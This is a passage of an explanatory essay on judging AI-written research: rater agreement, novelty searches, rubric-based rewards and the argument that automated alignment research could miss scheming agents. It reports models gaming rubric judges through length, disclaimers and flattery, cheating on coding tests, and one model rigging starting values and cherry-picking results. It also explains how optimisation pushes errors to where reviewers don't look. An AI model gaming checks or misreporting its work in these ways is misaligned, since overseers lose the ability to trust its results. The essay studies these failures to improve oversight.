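Discussion raised the researchers' agreement only for confident judgments. Agreement fell for the rest and did not rise overall. Talking to a colleague may have helped the researchers recognise which of their opinions others would share. Simply averaging a confident researcher's first scores with their partner's gave 57%, no better than the researcher's scores alone. The 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, so the true figure could easily be from 56% to 80%. Confident judgments made up less than a fifth of the total.

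To build a benchmark for AI models, the team kept pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 in total. Other researchers' scores matched the confident researcher's preference 77% of the time, which the team used as its estimate of human performance. That estimate could have been anywhere from 70% to 82% if the team had dropped different pairs to enforce the limit. One researcher's preference counted as the correct answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, so the benchmark partly measures how well others can predict that person's taste.

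The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the preferred answers 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance, though newer models have since come out. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. That seems fair for the human judges, at least before the discussions, since they had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each.

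Another test in the same study suggests that breaking down the judgment might help the models. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which was easier to complete and which was more novel. The models' answers about novelty had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, compared with only 0.07 to 0.23 for their answers about importance. Choosing the researchers' favourite 60% of the time corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. Yet the models' overall preferences closely matched their answers about importance and had little to do with their answers about novelty. The novelty answers therefore seem to contain useful information that the models didn't use in their overall preferences. The test had only 92 overlapping pairs, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

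A model can also come close to human judgments overall and still miss the best proposal. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), one AI judge ordered 80.5% of pairs the same way as a human panel, compared with 83.1% for individual reviewers. But it picked the panel's favourite for only 55% of 20 research questions, while the reviewers did so for 70%.

### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used Fable 5 to sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The last column below lists what might resolve each kind.

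| Main cause | Share | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Rereading |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Literature search |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Asking the author |
| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% | Clearer instructions |
| They expected different results | 23% | An experiment, where possible |
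| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | Agreed priorities |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

The first four causes add up to 37%, and junior raters could help with all of them. Before a senior rater opens a proposal, a student could summarise it, get the author to clarify confusing passages and attach the closest earlier papers. If this removed all 37% of the disagreements and changed nothing else, agreement would rise from 53% to

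0.53 + 0.37 × 0.47 = 0.70

That is probably too optimistic. When agreement is this close to chance, many of the agreements are luck too. Two researchers may prefer the same proposal only because one of them misread it, and correcting the mistake would make them disagree. The discussions let researchers correct misreadings, yet overall agreement didn't rise.

The categories also overlap. In one discussion, a researcher liked a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) leave detectable traces. She saw it as a simple first step and said she hadn't seen relevant papers, but her partner thought it lacked novelty. They might have disagreed because they weighed novelty differently or because they knew different papers.

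Different expectations about results are the largest cause, and raters can turn some of them into forecasts. Suppose one senior rater gives the probe an 80% chance of working on a second model and another gives it 30%. If a student runs the test and the probe works, their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.49. Fifty such results would be good evidence of who is the better judge, though one is not enough. Some of the disputed expectations were about how future AI systems will behave, which nobody can test yet.

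Even if all raters expected the same results, they would still weigh factors such as importance and tractability differently. A laboratory could set the weights once for all its raters, for example by deciding that a tractable project on a moderately important problem ranks above a project on a critical problem that is unlikely to succeed. This would make verdicts more consistent, but the laboratory's weights could still be wrong.

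### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

For some research, no experiment can settle the question. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, study questions like this, such as whether a moral theory is right. They propose that people who disagree about a conclusion can often still agree about the quality of an argument for or against it. Their dataset contains 951 critiques of short texts. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 overall and on separate qualities, including:

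- centrality, or how much the text depends on the point under attack
- strength, or how successfully the critique attacks that point
- correctness, or how far the critique's claims are true
- clarity, or how unambiguous the critique is after careful reading.

One text contains an argument that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of her beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave it 0.05 or less overall, presumably because the premise only reports what she believes. Another critique is that calling all her beliefs true is itself a moral claim, and the same raters gave it at least 0.95. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the first critique 0.9.

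To test agreement, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings. They were told to change a score only for a reason, not because others disagreed. On a combined measure, first scores differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the rater, and final scores differed by 0.06 to 0.07. Only three large disagreements remained. In one case, the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was, though they held opposite views about its conclusion.

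Some of this agreement may just reflect the hours the raters spent talking to one another. But Cooper had rechecked most of her scores before seeing anyone else's, and this alone reduced her distance from the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. Asking raters to recheck their scores takes much less time than a meeting and may bring much of the benefit.

The dataset also shows a danger in breaking judgments down. Four people rated a critique of approval voting, which lets voters support several candidates. The critique argued that voters would still have to think strategically.

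| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Centrality × strength | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The strength scores are up to 0.39 apart, but the overall scores differ by at most 0.08. Rater B seems to have seen a strong attack on a minor point, while rater A saw a weaker attack on a more important one. Cooper and colleagues find this choice so ambiguous that they multiply the two scores and advise against using either alone. Similarly, one senior rater might call the probe paper a small step on an important problem and another might call it a large step on a small problem, even though they value the paper equally. Measuring agreement on each part would then understate how much they agree.

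### Novelty as a search for earlier work

Part of judging novelty is finding out what already exists. Reviewers who only have to give a score may not look very hard.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 79 researchers in language technology, mostly doctoral students and postdocs, to review anonymous research ideas. Other researchers had written 49 of the ideas, and an AI agent had produced the rest. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas scored 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.73 with novelty and 0.85 with excitement, but only 0.10 with feasibility.

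The reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each review. In 80 of the 298 reviews, they linked to earlier papers to explain why an idea wasn't new. In the others, they may have searched and found nothing, or not searched at all. They agreed only 56.1% of the time on which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter, compared with 71.9% for ICLR 2024 reviewers by the same measure. ICLR reviewers could see results, which probably makes a paper easier to judge than an idea.

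Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, instead asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed significantly from earlier work, without acknowledging the source. Automated plagiarism detectors did not reliably catch such copying. The two studies' results aren't directly comparable, but people probably find more copying when they are asked to look for it.

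Moussa, Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *ScholarEval*, show how to divide this search into steps. Their system uses a language model to:

1. list the ways in which an idea could contribute, such as its method, data or form of evaluation
2. search for papers on each of these and score their relevance from 1 to 5
3. add papers that the most relevant ones cite, along with similar papers
4. compare the idea with each paper on every listed contribution
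5. describe what is new and what isn't, with citations.

Moussa and colleagues tested the system on 117 ideas against 1,076 points that experts had checked. It covered over 20% more of these points, in relative terms, than OpenAI's deep research agent. The points also concerned the ideas' soundness, so the result doesn't measure novelty alone.

A junior rater could follow the same steps for the probe paper. If an earlier paper used the same kind of probe to detect false statements, the rater could compare the two papers' methods, datasets and results so that a senior rater can judge how much the difference matters. *NoveltyScope* (2026) warns that a ranked list of related papers leaves this comparison to the reader, and that papers may describe similar mechanisms in different terms. A junior rater who searches only for "deception" could miss a paper on "strategic misreporting" that describes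 the same probe. The rater also needs a cut-off date for the search. *PRISM* (2026), which tests reviewers' novelty claims, excludes papers published after the submission year, since the reviewer could not have known them.

It is hard to know when a search is complete. According to *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes another automated system, evaluating such searches is difficult because nobody has an agreed list of the papers they should find. A laboratory could make a rough estimate by having two raters search independently. If one finds 12 relevant papers, the other finds 10 and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

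12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The raters have found 14 papers between them, so they have probably missed about one. If only 4 papers appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 30, and they would have missed about 12. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes the searches are independent, so two students using the same search engine or AI system would underestimate how many papers they had missed.

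Comparing a system's novelty scores with reviewers' scores is a poor test of a search. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (2026) describes samples of ICLR papers whose reviewers agreed that novelty was high or low. That rating matched the conference's accept-or-reject decision for at least 93.5% of the papers. Among accepted papers alone, none of the automatic novelty measures tested correlated significantly with the reviewers' ratings. A measure can therefore appear to detect novelty when it only detects papers that reviewers like.

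### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

A good judgment of an idea should say something about how the research will turn out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested this by having 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from a language model. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the changes from the original scores:

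| Score | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the work began, reviewers rated the AI ideas higher for expected effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards, the human ideas scored higher, 4.78 to 4.13, but the difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. These figures don't show whether reviewers could pick out the better ideas within each group, and they provide little evidence about the ideas current models produce.

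The fall in novelty is odd, because running an experiment doesn't change what earlier papers contain. Reviewers of the finished projects may have noticed similarities to earlier work that the short descriptions didn't show. Disappointing results may also have made the ideas seem less original. A separate literature search would help tell these explanations apart.

Si and colleagues' results suggest that a laboratory should run a small pilot of each idea before asking senior raters to choose between them. The pilots give raters some evidence of how well the ideas work, so they have to guess less, but raters still have to judge whether the problem is worth solving.

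### Do judgments of importance predict anything?

Reviewers agreed little about importance in the figures from journals and grant panels, and a judgment that depends heavily on who makes it can't be a good predictor. Experience might still improve individual predictions. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested this in management research in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*. They reduced 120 recent articles to short pitches containing only the research question and theory. They then asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members, and 174 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, which of four journal tiers had published each article. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

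| Raters | Average individual | Majority vote, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Editors and board members | 36.2% | 41.6% |
| Doctoral and postdoctoral researchers | 31.7% | 40.8% |

The editors did somewhat better individually. The junior group had many more votes per pitch, but when Gong and colleagues drew junior panels the same size as the editors' panels, the two groups' majority votes were about equally accurate. None of career stage, confidence or familiarity with the topic predicted who would be right.

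This is weak evidence against senior judgment. The pitches left out the methods and results, which the journals had seen, and a journal's rank isn't the same as an article's importance. Still, the pitches contained more information than the raters used. Gong and colleagues trained small language models on 4,479 other pitches labelled with their journal tier, and the best was right 59.2% of the time. The editors had no such practice before answering. The models learned which journals publish what, including any prejudices in the journals' choices.

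Citations are another possible outcome to predict. They come from a whole field instead of a few editors, but fashionable topics also attract more of them. An early attempt, *TastyBench*, found that leading models were bad at predicting how quickly papers would gain citations, and suggested that citation speed might be a flawed measure of taste.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) got much better results by training models for the task. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had significantly more citations. A model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and chose a paper. It received a reward of 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. In testing, an answer counted only if the model chose the same paper when the pair was shown in either order.

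The best trained model was right on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. It scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were newer than its training data. GPT-5.4, without this training, scored 81.6% on the main test. Training still helped when Tong and colleagues matched papers by author or by topic, so the model wasn't relying only on famous names or popular subjects.

The trained model also picked the paper with the higher review scores in 88.5% of pairs from ICLR. This suggests that reviewers and the researchers who later cite a paper respond to some of the same features. The evidence that review scores predict citations is indirect, because Tong and colleagues didn't compare individual papers' scores with their later citations. Reviewers and citing researchers could also overrate the same papers.

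A prediction from the abstract can't replace the checks. If the probe paper's test data had leaked into its training data, the abstract would read the same, so the model would predict the same success. Tong and colleagues also acknowledge that some important papers attract few citations at first. They then used a trained judge as the reward for a second model that proposes research ideas. Other language models chose its ideas over the untrained version's in 81.5% of cases, but nobody carried the ideas out. This is a serious gap, given the fall in scores that Si and colleagues observed.

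A laboratory could test its own senior raters more directly. They would score new papers for importance, and several years later a different group of researchers would record which results other people had built on, replicated or abandoned. The laboratory should include some papers that the senior raters scored low, so that it can find out which good ones they missed.

### Testing taste by its results

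One part of taste produces results within days. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its benchmark gives the model a problem and tests the other two abilities. The model describes an experiment in words, a separate AI agent writes and runs the code, and the model reads the agent's report before choosing the next experiment. The same agent writes the code for every model tested, so a model's own programming skill should make little difference.

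Each of the eight tasks has a numerical score, such as how well a trained model performs, and a budget of 40 hours on one high-end processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each as the baseline. If a model reaches the expert's final score in 20 hours instead of 40, it has twice the expert's taste by this measure:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time / model's computing time for the same score

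The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On these tasks, a model chose experiments better than the best expert did, while Fable 5 only narrowly beat chance at predicting researchers' preferences in TASTE. The comparison is not exact, because Opus 5.5 is the newer model. The tasks also differ, since a model can learn from each result in TasteVal but in TASTE has to guess what particular people value before anyone has run an experiment.

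Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to score and give quick feedback, but much research is slow to give feedback and hard to score. For the probe paper, a laboratory could give a second agent the same starting data and computing budget, and compare the accuracy each agent reaches on a clean test set. If the second agent does as well in a quarter of the time, the first one probably chose its experiments badly. A junior rater could run that comparison, though it wouldn't show whether the problem was worth studying.

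## What errors can pass every check, and does training on the checks add to them?

A paper can pass every check and still reach a false conclusion. Suppose the probe paper has none of the faults from the earlier examples, so its code, data, significance test and citations are sound. Its conclusion may still be wrong, because the agent obtained every deceptive answer by telling a model to lie.

Suppose half of the 500 test answers are lies. The probe flags 230 of the 250 lies and clears 230 of the 250 honest answers, which gives the reported 92% accuracy. Another team later collects 100 answers in which a model deceived people without being told to, such as to hide a failed task. The probe flags 11 of them, barely above the 8% of honest answers it flags, so it is nearly useless against the deception that safety researchers worry about. It had learned to detect the effects of the instruction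 to lie, and the original data could not show this because the model in it lied exactly when told to.

The statistics were correct for the kind of answers tested. The citations were correct too, but the earlier papers share the probe paper's weakness if they also relied on models told to lie.

A laboratory that knows about this problem could add a check for whether the paper tests a model that deceived without being instructed to. An agent could pass this check by training a model to deceive and testing the probe on it. Someone would then have to decide whether a model trained to deceive resembles one that started deceiving on its own, which is much the same judgment as before.

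### The argument of Bowkis and colleagues

In their May 2026 paper, Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors like this could make automated alignment research fail even if no agent is trying to sabotage it. They imagine agents and people studying a new, more capable agent and combining their results into an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). Two parts of this work are especially hard to supervise.

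One difficulty is measuring the right thing. Researchers can't safely give an advanced agent the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to rely on proxies such as probes.

The other is combining evidence that shares assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all suggest an agent is safe, but all depend on the same theory of how agents behave. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the odds of scheming are even before anyone reads the papers, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, so the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence at all. The probability of scheming is then

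0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.051

or about 5%, which is fifty times higher. Every paper could be free of errors and the assessment would still be badly wrong.

Papers can share uncertainty because the same AI model wrote them, their reviewers have the same biases, or they use the same methods. Some of these links may be hard to see. A laboratory could reduce the problem by basing its assessment on a few key papers, but if an agent selects them, the laboratory has to trust the agent's selection.

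Bowkis and colleagues doubt that splitting the work solves either problem. Some parts will still need judgment, such as deciding how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the agent in question. Existing methods for supervising AI by splitting up tasks assume that one person can judge each part correctly, but experts may disagree about these parts or share a mistaken view. The methods also combine the parts too simply. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue over a claim by breaking it down into a deductive argument, so the claim follows if every step is true. But in a safety assessment, each part produces a probability, and combining them requires knowing how they depend on one another.

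They concede that splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but say it is an open question how often this is true in alignment research. For the probe paper, it is true of the code, statistics and citations. It is less clear for the remaining question, whether instructed lies are a fair stand-in for deception. That question is narrower than whether the paper is right, but most of the difficulty is in answering it. Splitting gives the senior rater more time for it, which doesn't help if senior raters are systematically wrong about it.

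Later research often corrects such mistakes. Physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because a developer might deploy a dangerous agent before anyone finds the error. The danger is smaller for a single paper, unless someone relies on its probe to decide whether a model is safe.

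### Code that passes its tests

Their argument is theoretical, but there are some measurements from software of what automated checks miss. Open-source projects have both automated tests and maintainers, the experienced programmers who decide which changes to accept. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, by AI agents. Of these, 265 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real software problems. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

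The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across five models, the average success rate was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests.

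The maintainers rejected some patches for untidy code, but they also rejected patches that broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem, which you would expect tests to catch. The tests rarely failed a valid patch. When METR had maintainers review failed patches for 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one of the problems. The tests were therefore much better at identifying bad patches than at confirming good ones. Other tests may be too strict, since OpenAI warns that tests written for one particular change can reject a different solution that also works.

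The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents had a single attempt with no feedback, so current agents may well do better. The faults may also be quick to repair. In an earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), reviewers judged none of four patches that had passed the tests ready to use. They estimated that repairs would take 26 minutes on average, while the projects' own programmers had needed 1.3 hours to do such tasks from scratch. Formatting problems were about as common in these four patches as in eleven that had failed the tests. The sample is small, but this hints that passing a check is weak evidence about qualities the check doesn't cover.

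Maintainers miss problems as well. Barnett (2026, *Who Finishes the Job?*) followed 6,774 AI-written changes that popular projects had accepted, along with 5,044 human ones from the same projects. The AI-written changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix.

Better checks can let fewer errors through. For the benchmark in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers defined what counts as an acceptable change to their own projects. Cognition reports that the benchmark's rate of wrongly accepted solutions is 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, some of the criteria are "blockers", which a solution must meet to pass. Each task took about 40 hours of work, which is far too much for a single paper.

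### How a rubric score becomes a reward

A developer can use checks to train an agent as well as to sort its finished work. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes a way to do this for questions that have no single right answer. A language model receives a question and a good reference answer, and writes a list of weighted criteria. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake. During training, another model judges which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted result becomes the reward. In a common version,

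reward = (weight of good features present + weight of bad features absent) / total weight

The model being trained answers each question several times. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for that question, then makes answers like the above-average ones more likely.

Rubrics can improve on a reward that depends only on the final answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right. It also cites work in which combining rubric rewards with right-or-wrong rewards did better than either alone.

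But the reward depends on what the judge finds. The version of the probe paper that scored 62.5% would gain 20 points whether the agent removed the overlapping answers from its training data or reworded them so that a search for identical text no longer found them.

### Why errors collect where raters don't look

Rejecting bad papers already changes the mix of errors that remain. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers have leaked test data and another 100 have unrepresentative test data. If raters catch 95% of the papers with leaks but only 10% of those with unrepresentative data, 95 faulty papers get through, and 90 of them have unrepresentative data.

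Training also changes what the agent writes next. Leaks lower its reward, so they become rarer. Unrepresentative data rarely lower it, and may even raise it if they make high accuracy easier to reach. If 20 of the next 1,000 papers have leaks and 300 have unrepresentative data, raters reject 49 papers and let 271 faulty ones through. Rejections fall by half, so the laboratory may conclude that its agent has improved, although nearly three times as many faulty papers now pass.

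Bowkis and colleagues call this "optimisation pressure", and expect it to concentrate an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They also expect agents to make mistakes that reviewers aren't used to looking for, such as putting a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A laboratory can produce some of the same pressure without training, by having agents write many papers and keeping those with the highest scores.

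### Why rewarding only correctness favours safe work

An agent can also raise its score by choosing an easier question. Suppose it can write either a routine variation on an old probe, which passes every check 95% of the time, or an ambitious paper on a new kind of deception, which passes 40% of the time. The reward is 1 for passing and 0 otherwise. If the agent tries each kind four times, the average reward is

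(4 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.40) / 8 = 0.675

Routine papers score 0.275 above this average and ambitious ones score 0.275 below it, so training makes routine papers more likely, even if the checks are perfect.

Multiplying the reward by a rating of importance would favor the ambitious paper if its rating were more than about 2.4 times (0.95/0.40) that of the routine one. But this puts a senior judgment, or a prediction of it, back into the reward, and the agent could learn to exaggerate its paper's importance. Assigning the question removes the agent's choice of question, but people then have to come up with the questions, and the agent may still choose an easy way to answer them.

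### What models have learned to exploit

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model learns to exploit its judge. They trained a small language model to answer medical and science questions, with an AI judge awarding the reward. The judge was weak (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and stronger (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. Three leading models of early 2026 then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. At intervals during training, the team counted how many of the model's newly earned credits on rubric criteria all three leading models rejected.

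| Questions | Training judge | Rejected credits, early in training | Rejected credits, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 39% | 65% |
| Science | Weak | 63% | 75% |
| Medicine | Stronger | 15–21% | No upward trend |
| Science | Stronger | 19–28% | No upward trend |

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising after the leading models' scores had levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model improved until step 200 of training, then lost a quarter of that gain by step 450.

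The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but both made the same kinds. In a third of the cases, a criterion had two parts and the judge gave credit for an answer that met only one. In about a fifth, the judge gave credit for an answer that was merely on the right topic. A junior rater could easily make the first mistake on the item "states how many answers the paper tested and how it obtained them". Splitting the item in two would prevent it.

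A more accurate judge solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three leading models compare medical answers from before and after training with the stronger judge. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality.

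This is probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and very little of it penalised errors. The answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can satisfy many safety criteria by adding a standard disclaimer. Similarly, the probe paper could pass "discusses limitations" by admitting in one sentence that instructed lies may differ from other deception, while its title and abstract still claimed that the probe detects deception.

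These experiments trained a small, old model, with only one run per setting, and the final graders were AI models that may miss the same errors as the judges. But other researchers have also seen rubric gaming. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by He and colleagues in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery and wordiness as known problems.

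Leading models also cheat on automated tests. Bowkis and colleagues cite results in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. In June 2026 METR detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR was estimating the length of the tasks, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. R&D World reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider either figure reliable. An agent's research record would be unreliable in the same way if its raters couldn't tell which results it had obtained honestly.

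### Training an agent to replicate papers

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, August 2026) applied rubric rewards to research itself. The researchers copied 100 papers in machine learning and related sciences, removed a figure from each copy, and had an agent, Faraday, recreate the figure by running its own experiments. This produced 310 tasks, 242 for training and 68 for testing. Faraday had an hour and a fraction of one processor, so it often had to design a smaller version of the original experiment. It could use a larger AI model to write code.

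Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a separate rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the rubric would concentrate on the paper's claims and not on details such as the range of an axis. A judge based on GPT-5.5 then scored each attempt from 0 to 1 on five qualities:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
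- how well the agent used its limited computing power
- whether it followed its instructions and didn't cheat.

The reward was the average of the five, over three runs of the judge. The judge could see the original figure, read the full record of the agent's work and rerun its code. Faraday never saw the rubric.

After training, Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. These scores came from the judge used to train it, so gaming could have inflated them. Falck and colleagues therefore asked people who had doctorates or were working towards them to rank attempts at some of the tasks. If there were no ties, the reported correlations mean that the judge ordered about 60% of pairs the same way as a person, compared with 65% for two people and 83% for two runs of the judge. The judge was much more consistent than people,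 but matched them only slightly more often than chance. The team had picked tasks on which this judge and a simpler one disagreed, so the judge may match people more often on ordinary tasks.

In another comparison, people preferred Faraday's attempt to both rivals' in 29 of 41 cases. The judge had already given Faraday a large advantage in these cases, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer Faraday's attempts in general.

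Some individual attempts are more encouraging. One task was to show that a small neural network can learn to produce a regular pulse. When training failed, Faraday's coding assistant began to build the finished network by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5 chose starting values that pushed the network towards the right answer, then picked a moment in training when the result looked good. A judge that saw only the final figures might have rated both attempts highly.

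Replication also prevents an agent from choosing a trivial question, because the question comes from the original paper. The agent can still make the question easier when it scales down the experiment. The team asked researchers from four of the original papers for comments, and one criticism was that "the problem selected is probably too easy".

### Hidden rubrics, rotated checks and audits

Hiding the rubric prevents an agent from writing its paper around the exact wording of the criteria, but the agent can still learn what earns reward. Mahmoud and colleagues also hid the rubrics from their model during training, and it still learned to exploit them. They compared the model's answers without a rubric to its answers when it could read one. With the stronger judge, the two kept growing more alike until the end of training, because the model was gradually learning from the rewards what the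 rubrics required.

If Faraday does behave more honestly than other agents, this is probably due more to the judge's access to the code and the full record than to the hidden rubric. Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole attempt afterwards is harder to game than a fixed test, but say they don't yet know whether this holds at a larger scale.

Rotating the checks during training makes it harder for a model to rely on one trick. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a simple version in which each training step uses a random selection of the rubric's criteria. All answers to the same question are scored on the same selection, so the comparison between them is fair. Rotation should weaken strategies such as opening every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organised", although the summary still earns reward whenever that criterion is selected. If the rubric has no criterion about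 unrepresentative data, rotation won't help catch that problem.

Adding new criteria during training is more promising, because raters can respond to what the agent has started to do. If it begins to add empty disclaimers, they can write a criterion that penalises a paper whose abstract ignores the paper's stated limitations, but only once someone has noticed the disclaimers.

Senior audits can detect a decline in quality that the rubric misses, if the senior rater reads a random sample of high-scoring papers without looking at the rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the leading models recognised the decline only when they judged without the rubric. A laboratory could audit papers from several stages of training and stop training if the rubric scores keep rising while the senior raters' verdicts don't improve. The number of papers it audits depends on how much senior time is available.

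The laboratory should keep the senior raters' audit verdicts out of the reward. If it trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write papers that persuade senior raters, and the audits will no longer provide an independent test. Turning an auditor's finding into a new check is safer, though the agent may eventually learn to exploit that check too.

Audits also can't catch errors that senior raters share, such as accepting instructed lies as a fair test of deception. To find out which errors escape, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. A laboratory that knows a probe fails on uninstructed deception could include a version of the probe paper that uses it, and see whether anyone asks how the lies were produced.

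## How should senior time be spent?

In a split evaluation, senior raters write the checks, settle disputes, judge importance and audit papers, so time spent on one task is taken from the others. Several journals, funders and research organisations already ration expert time, and a laboratory could borrow some of their rules.

### Journals that set importance aside

PLOS ONE publishes research in more than two hundred subject areas. It judges papers on their validity, methods and ethics, not on their perceived significance, according to its *Journal Information*. Its guide for editors lists questions such as whether the statistics meet a high technical standard and whether the data support the conclusions, then adds "DO NOT consider novelty". PLOS ONE could therefore accept the probe paper even if it were a routine variation on older work.

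TMLR (Transactions on Machine Learning Research) uses two questions to decide whether to accept a paper. The more important one, according to its *Acceptance Criteria*, is whether accurate and convincing evidence supports the paper's claims. The other is whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings and could understand them from the paper. Reviewers who are unsure about interest should assume that someone would be interested, and they may not reject a paper for lacking novelty or significance. The journal expresses its more speculative opinions about importance through labels such as "Featured" and "Outstanding", so a mistake about importance doesn't keep sound work out.

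TMLR also lets authors narrow their claims to match their evidence. The probe paper could meet the first criterion by claiming only to detect lies that a model was told to tell. It might still fail the second, because TMLR considers papers produced by current AI systems with little human involvement unlikely to meet that criterion.

Both journals can set importance aside because they don't have to choose between sound papers. A laboratory has to decide which results to follow up, so it can postpone judging importance but can't avoid it. Neither journal gives the easier questions to junior people, either.

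PLOS ONE also offers Registered Reports, which move expert judgment to an earlier stage. Reviewers assess a study's rationale and methods before the results exist, and the journal accepts the paper in principle. Once the study is done, they check whether the authors followed the plan, whether any changes make sense and whether the data support the conclusions. A student could do much of the first check by comparing the plan with the paper. This order would suit AI agents well. Before the agent ran anything for the probe paper, a senior rater could have spent twenty minutes on the plan and asked where the deceptive answers would come from.

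### Separate scores at the NIH

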